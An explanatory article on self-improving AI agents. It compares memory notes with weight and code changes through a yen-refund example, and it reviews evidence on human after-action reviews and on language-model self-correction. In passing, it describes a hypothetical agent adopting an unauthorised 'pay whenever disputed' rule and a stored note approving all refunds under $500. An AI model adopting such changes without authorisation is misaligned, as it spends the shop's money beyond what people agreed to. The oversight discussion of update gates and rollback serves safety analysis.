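# Self-improving AI agents: written reflection compared with changes to weights and code

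## What it means for an agent to improve itself

A self-improving AI agent uses the record of its own work to change how it works later. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that runs in a loop with tools so that it can act towards a goal. For example, it might look up an order, issue a refund, read the payment system's reply and then decide what to do next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it just once.

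Researchers imagined self-improving machines long before language models existed. One example is the Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Today's agents use more practical methods. An agent can write down what happened, why, and what to do next time, then read this written reflection before later tasks. Or it can change the numerical weights or program code that produce its behaviour, which is called self-modification. Researchers are studying both methods extensively. Chen, Wang and Qu gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them appeared in 2026, though their search favoured recent papers.

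### The parts of an agent

The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them. Training sets them, and they determine how the model responds to text. The scaffold, also known as the harness, is the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scaffold, which includes a fixed instruction text that precedes every call to the model, code that passes the model's requests to tools such as a file reader, and code that picks the final answer out of the model's response.

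The memory store is the set of files, or the database, that holds the agent's notes between sessions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts it as part of the scaffold and defines an agent as weights plus scaffold. For comparing notes with code, it makes more sense to treat the store separately, because a computer executes code while a model only reads notes. The store can be as simple as a folder of files, as in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The model issues commands to view, create, edit or delete files, and the developer's application carries them out. The model is automatically instructed to look through the folder before it does anything else. The guide's worked example is a customer-service agent whose folder contains a file of refund policies.

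An agent can be called self-improving even when a different model decides how to change it. In the system that Hebbar and colleagues built, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of an agent running on gpt-oss-120b and decides what to change in that agent's weights and scaffold. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) looks at who starts and steers the learning. By that criterion, if engineers choose the data and schedule the updates, the process is ordinary training, whatever the algorithm.

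### One error, three repairs

A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop. It reads the payment record, works out what the customer paid, and enters that amount in dollars or yen into a refund tool. Payment records often give amounts in a currency's smallest unit, such as cents. Under the rules in *Supported currencies*, a reference page from the payments company Stripe, 1000 means 10 US dollars, but 10 means 10 yen, because the yen has no cents. The agent keeps misreading the currency field and divides every amount by 100, as if every currency had cents. Dollar refunds are correct, but a customer who paid ¥5,000 gets back only ¥50.

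The first repair is a note in the memory store:

> Payment records give amounts in the currency's smallest unit. Check the currency field first. For JPY, do not divide by 100: 5000 means ¥5,000. Source: complaint on order 4417, 3 March, confirmed by finance.

The last sentence gives the note's provenance, meaning where it came from and what evidence supports it. When the next session starts, the agent opens the file and the model works with this text in its context. This changes the model's answer without changing its weights or any code. The model may still ignore the note, however. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes of this kind, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the model treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". Developers who want to block an action regardless of what the model decides have to use a separate mechanism.

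The second repair is a fine-tuning run, which means further training on a small set of chosen examples. Someone assembles, say, 500 payment records in yen, won and dollars, each with the correct refund. A training program repeatedly compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct ones more likely. If the agent itself produces the examples or the training instructions, this is self-training. Afterwards the model gets yen right without having to read a note. But nobody can identify which weights hold the yen lesson, and those weights also affect everything else the model does, so the run may also change how it answers complaints. Hebbar and colleagues use a common variant that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. An engineer can quickly remove the whole set but can't easily remove a single lesson from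 it.

The third repair is a patch to the scaffold's code, with the old line marked by a minus and the new one by a plus:

```
- refund = amount / 100
+ refund = amount if currency in NO_DECIMALS else amount / 100
```

Any programmer can read this line. It runs on every refund, whatever the model would have decided, so any mistake in it affects every refund. Stripe's page lists sixteen currencies without decimals, including the Ugandan shilling. But according to a note further down the page, amounts in shillings must still include two decimals for compatibility with older software, so 500 means 5 shillings. An agent that copied the list into its patch would overpay every Ugandan customer a hundredfold. A written reflection with the rule "never divide for currencies without cents" would cause the same error with the Icelandic króna.

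Ren and colleagues judge that changes to the scaffold, including notes, are generally faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights, which take more resources to make and affect the model's behaviour globally. However, *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), which presents an agent that rewrites its own weights on the job, lists added overhead at every step as a drawback of reflection and memory that its method avoids.

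### Retries and lasting changes

Suppose the Osaka customer writes back in the same conversation, and the agent rechecks the record, finds its mistake and sends the missing ¥4,950. This is a good outcome, but the agent has not improved, because the correction existed only in the working state of that conversation. Ren and colleagues distinguish this state from the agent's lasting configuration because the system typically discards it when the task ends. The agent will therefore repeat the mistake with the next customer from Japan and send only one per cent of the money owed.

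Researchers have several names for this divide. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates "intra-test-time" from "inter-test-time" evolution, and *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) distinguishes intra-episode from inter-episode methods. Gao and colleagues make the divide part of their definition of a self-evolving agent. The agent must change because of its own experience, the change must persist and alter later behaviour, and the agent must have some means of starting the learning itself. The retry does not meet the persistence requirement. Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent comments in writing on a failed attempt before trying again, is a borderline case.

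The part of an agent that changes does not determine how long the change lasts. Chen, Wang and Qu describe test-time training, which changes a model's weights during use, as lasting for a session, whereas edits to notes and scaffold accumulate indefinitely. A note may even outlast the model that wrote it, because if the shop replaces the model and keeps the folder, the new model starts by reading the old model's lessons.

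### The update loop

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, describe lasting improvement as a cycle that turns one version of the agent into the next. Without the terms that track the surrounding environment, the cycle looks like this, with t counting the passes:

| Step | Notation | What the symbols stand for |
|---|---|---|
| State | Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ) | A is the agent: its weights Θ, memory M, tools and skills T, and workflow W |
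| Run | τₜ ∼ π(Aₜ, gₜ) | τ is the log of what the agent did towards goal g; π gives the probability of each course of action |
| Feedback | fₜ = F(τₜ, gₜ) | F turns the log and the goal into a judgement f, such as a score or a comment |
| Proposed changes | Δₜ = P(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ) | P produces Δ, a set of candidate changes |
| Selection | δₜ from Δₜ, given ûₜ and cₜ | δ is the choice, which may be "no change"; û estimates usefulness; c is the condition for authorisation |
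| Commitment | Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δₜ) | U applies the change, revises it, ignores it or puts it in quarantine; Aₜ₊₁ is the agent that starts the next pass |

In the refund case, g is the request to refund the order and τ is a log that ends with a payment of ¥50. The sign ∼ means that this run is one draw from several possible runs. The same agent might get the next yen refund right by luck, so a single good run is weak evidence that a repair worked. The refund tool reported success, so the agent learns of the error only from the customer's complaint. This is external feedback, meaning evidence that the model did not produce. The proposals that follow are the note, the training run, the patch and perhaps a fourth, which is to pay the difference whenever a customer disputes an amount.

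The fourth proposal would probably do well on û, since customers who get their money stop complaining. But it would also pay anyone who invents an error, which nobody at the shop agreed to, so the loop needs c as well. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that one success shows a change was useful but does not authorize its wider use. They add that c covers only the controls in force at that step, which may omit things that users want.

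People can step in at any point of the cycle. A clerk who approves each payment during the run protects that customer's money but doesn't change the agent. Someone in finance can check the complaint before it counts as feedback, because the agent would learn the wrong lesson from a false one. An engineer can rule out whole classes of proposal, such as anything that touches the weights. An update gate, the check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect, fits naturally at selection. It can be a set of automatic tests or a manager's signature. At commitment, the shop can save the old state first, so that a rollback, a return to that saved state, is possible later.

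The shop can also control the agent in the next run, when the agent uses what it has stored. Chen, Feng and colleagues separate permission to store text from permission to act on it. The shop could let the agent keep the sentence "the manager approved a refund above the limit last week" as history without letting the agent treat it as authorisation for a payment today.

In practice, people fill only some of these posts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as working "with little to no human oversight", which makes the checks between tasks more important. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish a person in the loop, who reviews each change, from a person on the loop, who audits results and controls deployment but leaves the rest to automatic signals. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything. Nearly all the work they surveyed has a person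 on the loop. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses "self-improvement" more strictly, classing a system as a precursor if humans still validate and apply the substantive changes. Under that definition, a refund agent whose manager signs off every note would not qualify. Gao and colleagues set no such threshold, and their wider usage is better for a study of oversight because the stricter one would exclude the best-supervised agents.

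### What "bounded" means

In this comparison, self-improvement is bounded when the weights and code stay fixed and the only lasting change is text that people can read and delete. The yen note meets this condition, but the fine-tuning run and the patch do not, however small or well tested they are. Consumer products already let people read and delete such text. For example, Anthropic tells users in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that they can view all of the model's stored memories, sorted by subject, and change or remove any of them.

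Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, list reflections, workflows, playbooks, cheatsheets and optimised prompts as texts that can evolve while the model stays frozen. All of these fall inside the bound if people can access them. A script that the agent saves among its notes and later executes falls outside, because it is code wherever it is stored. The popular term "skill" covers cases on both sides of the bound. As Ren and colleagues point out, a skill may be an instruction, a memory entry, a tool or even a change in weights. SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data, falls outside because the text the model writes is used to change its weights. For this reason, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) singles it out as the case in which fixed weights no longer limit what a system can do.

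Other authors use "bounded" for different limits. Chen, Wang and Qu call self-refinement bounded when the system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself, so a fine-tuning run on refunds could qualify as long as the test stayed the same. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* uses "bounded recursive self-improvement" for a system that rewrites its own improvement mechanism within a limited domain. Such a system would be well outside the bound that the yen note stays within.

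A bound on the kind of change also doesn't limit how far or how fast a change spreads, or how many updates the agent makes. If the shop runs two thousand copies of the refund agent on one memory store, a wrong note can mislead all of them within minutes. An agent may write forty notes an hour, more than any clerk will read, and the single sentence "approve all refunds under $500" could cost more than a bad patch. Developers have to limit reach, speed and number of updates separately. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes into each session, and Anthropic advises developers who use the memory tool to cap the size of files and periodically delete those that haven't been read for a long time. These measures limit the quantity of notes but not the instructions in the remaining lines. Whether the bound on the kind of change holds in practice has to be tested.

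How do the risks of an agent learning from its own notes compare with the risks of it changing its weights or code, and how can people oversee each kind of change? Oversight differs because a manager can read the yen note in ten seconds, a programmer needs perhaps an afternoon to test the patch properly, and nobody can tell what the agent learned by reading its weights.

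## After-action reviews in human teams and how well they work

The yen note in the refund example came out of a short review. Someone compared what the customer should have received with what the agent paid, found out why the two differed and wrote down what to do next time. Soldiers have followed much the same steps since the mid-1970s, when the US Army introduced the after-action review, a structured discussion in which participants try to learn from a specific event without assigning blame. Medicine and aviation have adopted the practice, often under the name "debrief". Researchers have tested whether people perform better after a review in dozens of studies, and the results give a fair idea of what structured reflection can achieve and what it needs to work.

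### The Army's procedure

Senior officers used to deliver their verdict on a unit's performance as a lecture. The tone was usually negative, and the Army came to think that these lectures did more harm than good, according to the short history in *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology. In an after-action review the participants do most of the talking, while a facilitator asks open questions and keeps the group on the subject. As Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, describes it, the discussion always turns on four questions:

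1. What were we trying to do?
2. What took place?
3. What caused it?
4. What should we keep, and what should we change, next time?

Under Army guidelines, a team spends about a quarter of an after-action review on what was supposed to happen and what actually happened, a quarter on why it happened, and half on what to do next time.

A group that disagrees about the aim can't judge the result, so the Army defines its aims precisely. Garvin's example is to hit an enemy tank at 2,000 yards, at night, while it crosses uneven ground at 20 miles per hour, and to succeed 80% of the time. The group then has to agree on what happened. At the Army's training centres, about 600 experienced observers accompany an exercise of three to four thousand people, sensors track every vehicle and register hits and misses, and cameras and audio recorders capture the rest. The U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action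 Reviews* (2013) also requires the commander of the opposing force to explain his plan in a formal review. Soldiers in the field usually have none of this, so they pool their recollections, preferably on the same day, in a process Garvin compares to majority rule.

Causes are sometimes obvious. In Haiti a sergeant brought his convoy back hours late because a truck got stuck in the sand, and the review quickly established that he had not packed a tow bar. Units searching for weapons there needed three reviews, deciding first to put military police dogs in front, then to give a woman visible command of one unit, and finally to approach people in their homes rather than in the street. Garvin reports that results improved after each change. That is plausible, but the soldiers had no comparison town where they changed nothing, so something else may have contributed.

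Several rules protect people who admit mistakes. The Army's guide recommends naming the position ("the platoon leader") rather than the person, and the facilitator leaves at the end so the unit can talk in private. According to Garvin, superiors are not allowed to use an admission in a personnel evaluation, but they do punish concealment. One officer said that being caught hiding a fact was "death to your career".

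The unit also decides who is responsible for each change, retrains where necessary and rewrites its standing procedures if they caused the problem. A newer Army circular, summarised in the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), adds sharing lessons across the Army. None of this happens automatically. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* mentions an executive who read the review of a failed project and realised that the team was "discovering" mistakes it had already made twice. The Cove's *We train hard so why don't we always learn*, from an Australian Army site, warns that when templates lead people to label an observation "sustain" or "fix" before they discuss it, they skip asking why it happened.

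### What counts as a debrief

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) carried out a meta-analysis, which is a statistical pooling of earlier studies, to find out how much debriefs improve performance. They first had to decide what a debrief is, and they included a study only if the debrief had four elements:

- The participants work out lessons for themselves. Listening to a coach's feedback is not enough.
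- The purpose is improvement, which excludes performance appraisals.
- The discussion concerns specific events and not someone's general strengths and weaknesses.
- The information comes from more than one source. Members of a team can supply it to each other, but a person reviewing their own work needs an observer, a facilitator or an objective record such as a video.

The last requirement excludes private diaries. A nurse who writes every evening about what went wrong on the ward may well learn from it, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli did not count this as a debrief, so their results don't show whether diaries work. The results also can't show how much each element contributes, because every study in the pool had all four.

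### How large the effect is

The search found 1,561 references, and 31 studies qualified. These contained 46 separate samples with 2,136 people or teams. On average, debriefing improved performance by d = 0.67, where d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also give this as an improvement of 25%. Their percentages match the usual conversion of d into percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, the average performer who debriefs does better than about 75% of the comparison group, while an average member of that group does better than 50%. The 25% therefore doesn't mean that a team gets a quarter more work done.

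Three studies reported extremely large effects, with d between 2.83 and 4.71. Without them the average falls to 0.54, or 21%. Some of the differences between types of debrief shrink much more:

| Type of debrief | Samples | d, all samples | d, without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
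| Highly structured | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| With video or other media | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such media | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Team debrief about the team, scored on team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief about the team, scored on individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The effect size also varied with how researchers measured performance. Studies with objective measures, such as simulator scores, found d = 0.58, while those that relied on ratings found d = 1.07. The objective figure is safer to rely on because some of the ratings were people's ratings of themselves, and people who have just spent twenty minutes on a debrief may expect to have improved.

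Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefing at random. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers only compared the same people or teams before and after debriefing, and people usually get better at a task by repeating it. Samples with a separate control group showed a similar effect (0.72, against 0.63 for the before-and-after samples), so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But without randomisation, the teams that debriefed may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

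The average may also be too high because unpublished failures are missing, since the pool contained only two unpublished studies. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli calculate that it would take 108 missing studies with no effect to bring the average below 0.20, but only 16 to bring it below 0.50. One study that found no effect is *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a student thesis that followed discussion groups in undergraduate psychology courses for a semester and found that the reviews did not improve performance.

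A reasonable estimate of the effect of after-action reviews is about half a standard deviation, which is large for conversations that averaged 18 minutes. But the evidence comes mostly from training exercises, and only six samples involved real work.

The second large meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021, online 2020), pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger average effect, d = 0.79. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child-welfare agencies, the outcomes include attitudes (such as satisfaction and confidence), knowledge, and teamwork, as well as task performance. The higher average therefore doesn't show that debriefs improve performance more than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli thought.

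### Facilitators, recordings and structure

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about facilitators. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data, debriefs with a facilitator were three times as effective as those without, but the estimate for debriefs without one comes from two samples totaling 53 people or teams. Keiser and Arthur had more studies and found that the effect of a facilitator depends on the kind of review. Participant-led reviews worked best when a team was examining its performance as a team, or when the participants had an objective record of the event. QIC-WD reports that an expert leader worked better for individuals.

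This is more informative than a single average, but it still compares different studies. A hospital that lets teams run their own reviews may have more experienced teams, for example. Kumar and Somerville (2024), in *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education*, consider it still an open question how and why self-led debriefs affect results.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by giving otherwise similar people different kinds of debrief. Sohlin, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) ran a small one at a Copenhagen hospital, reported in *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*. They randomised 12 pairs, each a trainee doctor and a nurse. Every pair was to treat four virtual children, with conditions such as sepsis and anaphylaxis, and debrief for 20 minutes after each case. Half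 the pairs had an experienced facilitator, and the other half worked through the same script alone. A month later, two raters who didn't know which debrief each pair had received scored videos of the pairs treating a mannequin.

Teamwork improved by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale with a facilitator and by 1.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants nevertheless rated the facilitated debriefs as more effective, at 6.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9 for the self-guided ones. These results don't show that the two methods are equally good, because only ten pairs remained at the follow-up and the confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.7 points for the facilitator to one of 1.1 points for the script. Either would be large compared with the average gain of about 1.3 points. The trial also had no group without a debrief, so the gain may have come from the simulations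 or from the workshop that everyone attended beforehand. Participants in the self-guided pairs also had help with their reflection, from a script and a colleague who had watched the same emergency.

The disagreement about recordings is easier to resolve. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no benefit from video and similar aids, but Keiser and Arthur found that objective records consistently helped. *Evaluation of two strategies for debriefing simulation in the development of skills*, a randomised trial with teams practising newborn resuscitation, found that video added nothing when a facilitator led the discussion immediately afterwards. According to QIC-WD, records also matter less when an expert reviews an individual's performance. Recordings may help mainly when nobody in the room can supply the facts reliably, which would explain all of these findings. A trial that varied the facilitator and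 the recording separately could test this.

Researchers don't yet know how much structure a debrief needs. In the first meta-analysis, the advantage of highly structured debriefs almost disappears when outliers are removed, and only one sample had no structure at all. Keiser and Arthur found that more structure helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare. QIC-WD summarizes this as advice that structure isn't important, which overstates the finding for military teams. There is also little evidence to support dropping structure altogether.

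### Reviewing successes

People look for explanations mainly when something goes wrong. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether people would learn more if they examined their successes as well. The participants were 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli unit who were learning to navigate. Each memorised a route, walked it alone without looking at a map and then reviewed the walk with a commander for about 15 minutes. In one company the commanders asked only about failures, as they always had. In the other they also asked which decisions had led to the successful parts.

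Over three exercises of increasing difficulty, the average score rose from 54 to 71 in the company that reviewed only failures and from 46 to 76 in the company that reviewed both failures and successes. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Ellis and Davidi had to assign whole companies rather than randomise individual soldiers, and the company that reviewed both started lower, so it had more room to improve. The difference in improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the companies finished five points apart, while scores within each varied by about 20. The army also refused to allow a group with no review, so the study can't show what reviewing itself contributed.

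The interviews are more convincing. Ellis and Davidi asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure. At first the soldiers gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. After a week, soldiers in the company using the new reviews gave seven causes for a success too, while those in the other company still gave four. When the other company's commanders later adopted the new method, their soldiers also reached seven. More causes aren't necessarily better ones, but the soldiers were clearly examining events they had previously taken for granted. Ellis and Davidi suggest that doing so may reveal that a success was an accident.

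### How long the gains last

Most studies measure performance soon after the debrief, and the few that wait longer are less encouraging. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, researchers randomly assigned 84 people, mostly or entirely undergraduates, to practise on a fire-emergency simulator with or without reviews. When they returned about 12 weeks later, those who had held reviews had lost slightly more of their skill and regained it slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

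*Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* reports a randomised trial in which a computer ran the debrief after a simulated newborn resuscitation. The debriefed group scored better on nontechnical skills than a group without a debrief at the first session (p = 0.02). It also scored better at the second, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.08). With samples this small, neither trial rules out a lasting benefit. Both give a reason to repeat reviews, as the Army does, and to write what they find into procedures that don't depend on anyone's memory.

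### What may carry over to software agents

This kind of forgetting is less of a problem for an agent with a memory store, because its notes stay the same until someone changes them. The content of the notes matters more, and two elements of a debrief, specific events and outside evidence, should also work well there.

An agent's log lists every tool call and every reply in order, so a review of a single refund can begin with the kind of record that the Army needs hundreds of observers and sensors to produce. But the log may not show whether the result was right, and in the yen case only the customer's complaint did. An agent that rereads its log and writes down what probably went wrong is reviewing a specific event, but with only one source of information. Its reflection is closer to the nurse's diary than to a debrief, and the figure of half a standard deviation doesn't apply to it. Whether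 models can find their own errors without outside feedback has to be tested on models.

Adding a second model to discuss the log may not help much either, because both models would have the same evidence, while members of a human team usually saw different parts of the event. The complaint, the finance department's check and a test with a known correct answer would each add new evidence.

Reviewing successes may be useful for agents too. Dividing by 100 worked for dollars, so if the shop had reviewed only failures, it would have had nothing to examine until a Japanese customer lost money. If it had asked why the dollar refunds were correct and checked the answer against Stripe's currency list, it might have found the mistake earlier.

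The motivational benefits of reviews are less likely to carry over to AI agents. In Ellis and Davidi's study, commanders had to prompt soldiers to think about successes because success gives people little reason to keep looking for causes. A model will analyse whichever logs a developer gives it. The Army also believes that soldiers remember more when they discover a lesson for themselves, but an agent with fixed weights keeps only what is written to its store. A correct note from an engineer may therefore work as well as one the agent wrote.

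The rules against blame protect people's careers, which an agent doesn't have. Even for people, there is little direct evidence of how much these rules matter, since Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded punitive reviews. *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting* (Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) examined psychological safety, roughly whether people feel able to speak up without being punished. In the pilot, ten anaesthesia teams in a Swiss hospital used an app to debrief between anaesthetising one patient and another. Psychological safety made no detectable difference to the link between reflection and later performance, but ten teams are too few to rule one out. At the shop, a clerk who approved the ¥50 refund, or an engineer who never tested yen, may still hesitate to report the error, and the agent's review depends on such reports for outside evidence.

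## When language models can find their own errors

The refund agent learned of its yen mistake only because a customer complained. An agent can also try to catch such mistakes by checking its own work before it pays, but its only source of information is then itself. Researchers have been testing this kind of self-checking since 2023. How well it works depends mostly on how easy the task is to check and how often the model is right to begin with.

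### One round of self-critique

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the loop in a form that many later studies adopted. A single model does all the writing, under different instructions:

1. The model receives the task and writes an answer, such as "refund ¥50".
2. It receives the task and the answer, and writes a critique that should point to a specific passage and suggest a specific change.
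3. A program applies the stopping rule. It ends the loop if the critique contains an agreed signal, such as a high enough score, or after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in these experiments).
4. Otherwise the model receives the task again, with all its earlier answers and critiques, and writes a revised answer. The loop returns to step 2.

When a model retries a task, its last answer counts by default, even if an earlier one was better. In the tests reported in *CyberCorrect* (2026), 22.7% of simple retries made the output worse. A stricter system cut that share to 8.2%. It stopped when the errors no longer decreased or the answers swung back and forth, and it kept old versions so that it could restore one.

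Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when the critique comes from the model alone. The refund agent could catch its error this way if the model knows that the yen has no cents but failed to apply that knowledge. If the model doesn't know, rereading the log won't help, and the agent needs external feedback, such as a test payment, a currency list or a clerk's correction.

### When revision raises accuracy

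Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, a the share of those right answers that revision spoils, and b the share of wrong answers that it fixes. After one round, the right answers are the ones that survived plus the ones that revision repaired:

new accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Subtracting p gives the change:

change = (1 − p)b − pa

Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − p)b is greater than pa. Suppose the agent handles 100 refunds with p = 0.8, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Revision spoils 8 of the 80 correct refunds and fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The agent is three times as likely to fix a wrong refund as to spoil a correct one, but it starts with four times as many correct refunds as wrong ones.

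The condition for self-correction to raise accuracy gets much stricter as models improve. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the share of wrong answers a model fixes must be more than 3 times the share of right answers it spoils when it starts at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error.

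More rounds of revision don't solve this, because accuracy moves towards b/(a + b) if a and b stay constant. This limit is 75% in the refund example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes a limit of this kind. Revision raises a model's accuracy if it starts below the limit and lowers it if it starts above.

Developers can shift a and b by changing the instructions, but this usually doesn't improve both. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When they asked the question again, the model spoiled 8% of its right answers and fixed 45% of its wrong ones. When they told it to look for errors, it spoiled 22% and fixed 48%. Starting from 71%, the formula gives an accuracy of 78% after repeating the question and 69% after telling the model to look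 for errors.

### Early gains and the missing answer key

The first results came from Madaan and colleagues, who tried their loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25% to 75%, but its maths score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths problems, so it had little to revise.

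*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the other gains came from poor initial instructions. One of the seven tasks was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words, but the first instruction didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. The critique step then checked for missing words, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first instruction, coverage was 82% before revision and 75% after it.

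Access to the correct answers had inflated other results. In some earlier experiments on reasoning, a program compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key (one round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
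| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |

The formula explains the gap. If the program never asks the model to revise a right answer, a is zero and accuracy can't fall. On multiple-choice questions, even a model that just guessed again whenever it was wrong would improve. Reitich reconstructs the changes in the GPT-4 maths sample, where 191 of 200 first answers were right. With the key, the model fixed exactly four of its nine errors. Without it, the model finished with eight fewer right answers than it started with, so it must have spoiled between eight and 17. A shop couldn't rely on a key to correct its refund agent, because if it already had the correct refunds, it wouldn't need the agent to work them out.

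Some of the damage may come from the instruction to "find problems", which implies that problems exist. So Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording with GPT-4 Turbo. No wording produced a gain, and the smallest loss on GSM8K was half a point.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no study showing successful self-correction on general tasks from instructions alone. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of data. Models could generally repair an answer once they had good feedback, so the main difficulty was producing it.

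Kamoi and colleagues also identified exceptions in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also held that in a fair test, the first answer should be the best the system can give. If an agent can search the web only while revising, for example, a higher score may show only that searching helps.

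External feedback also has to be correct. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem where the first solution was right but failed tests that a model had generated from unreliable reference code. A model that relies on such tests will try to fix a program that already works.

### Models trained to check their work

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers well. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One risk is that the model learns to give a good first answer and then leave it alone. After one simpler form of fine-tuning, revision didn't change whether any answer was correct.

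Kumar and colleagues trained the model in two stages to avoid this. They first trained it to improve its second answers while keeping its first answers close to those of the original model. Then they rewarded both answers, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. Training required an answer key, but the model had none in the final test.

Before training, revising its answers cut the model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The main change was that the model made only 2% of its right answers wrong, down from 30%. The share of errors it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%, so it still left most of them uncorrected.

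Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often check their work without being told to. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight such models. Over 90% of the checks that followed a first complete answer left that answer unchanged. These checks took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Training on examples with more checks raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. The study doesn't count errors that a model catches before it reaches a first answer, so it probably understates the value of checking.

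Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five models the same chance to revise. On multiple-choice maths questions, people improved from 83% to 88% on average. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3%, and none of the other four improved. On a task of guessing a film review's rating, people's error fell by 18%, while every model's error rose, by 5% to 29%. Two models from the GPT-5 series showed the same overall pattern.

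A language model can correct its own answer without new information if checking is easier than solving, because a second pass adds computation. Tao and colleagues argue that rereading an answer can't make a model less uncertain because the answer contains no new information about the problem, but this is too strong as a general rule. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by going down the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and all four other models improved too.

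Results were weaker on tasks with no such list. On a benchmark with many kinds of reasoning task, the gains were larger where two judge models had rated the answers easier to verify, and negligible or negative for recommending films. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with generating several fresh answers and taking a vote, which might have been a better use of the extra computation.

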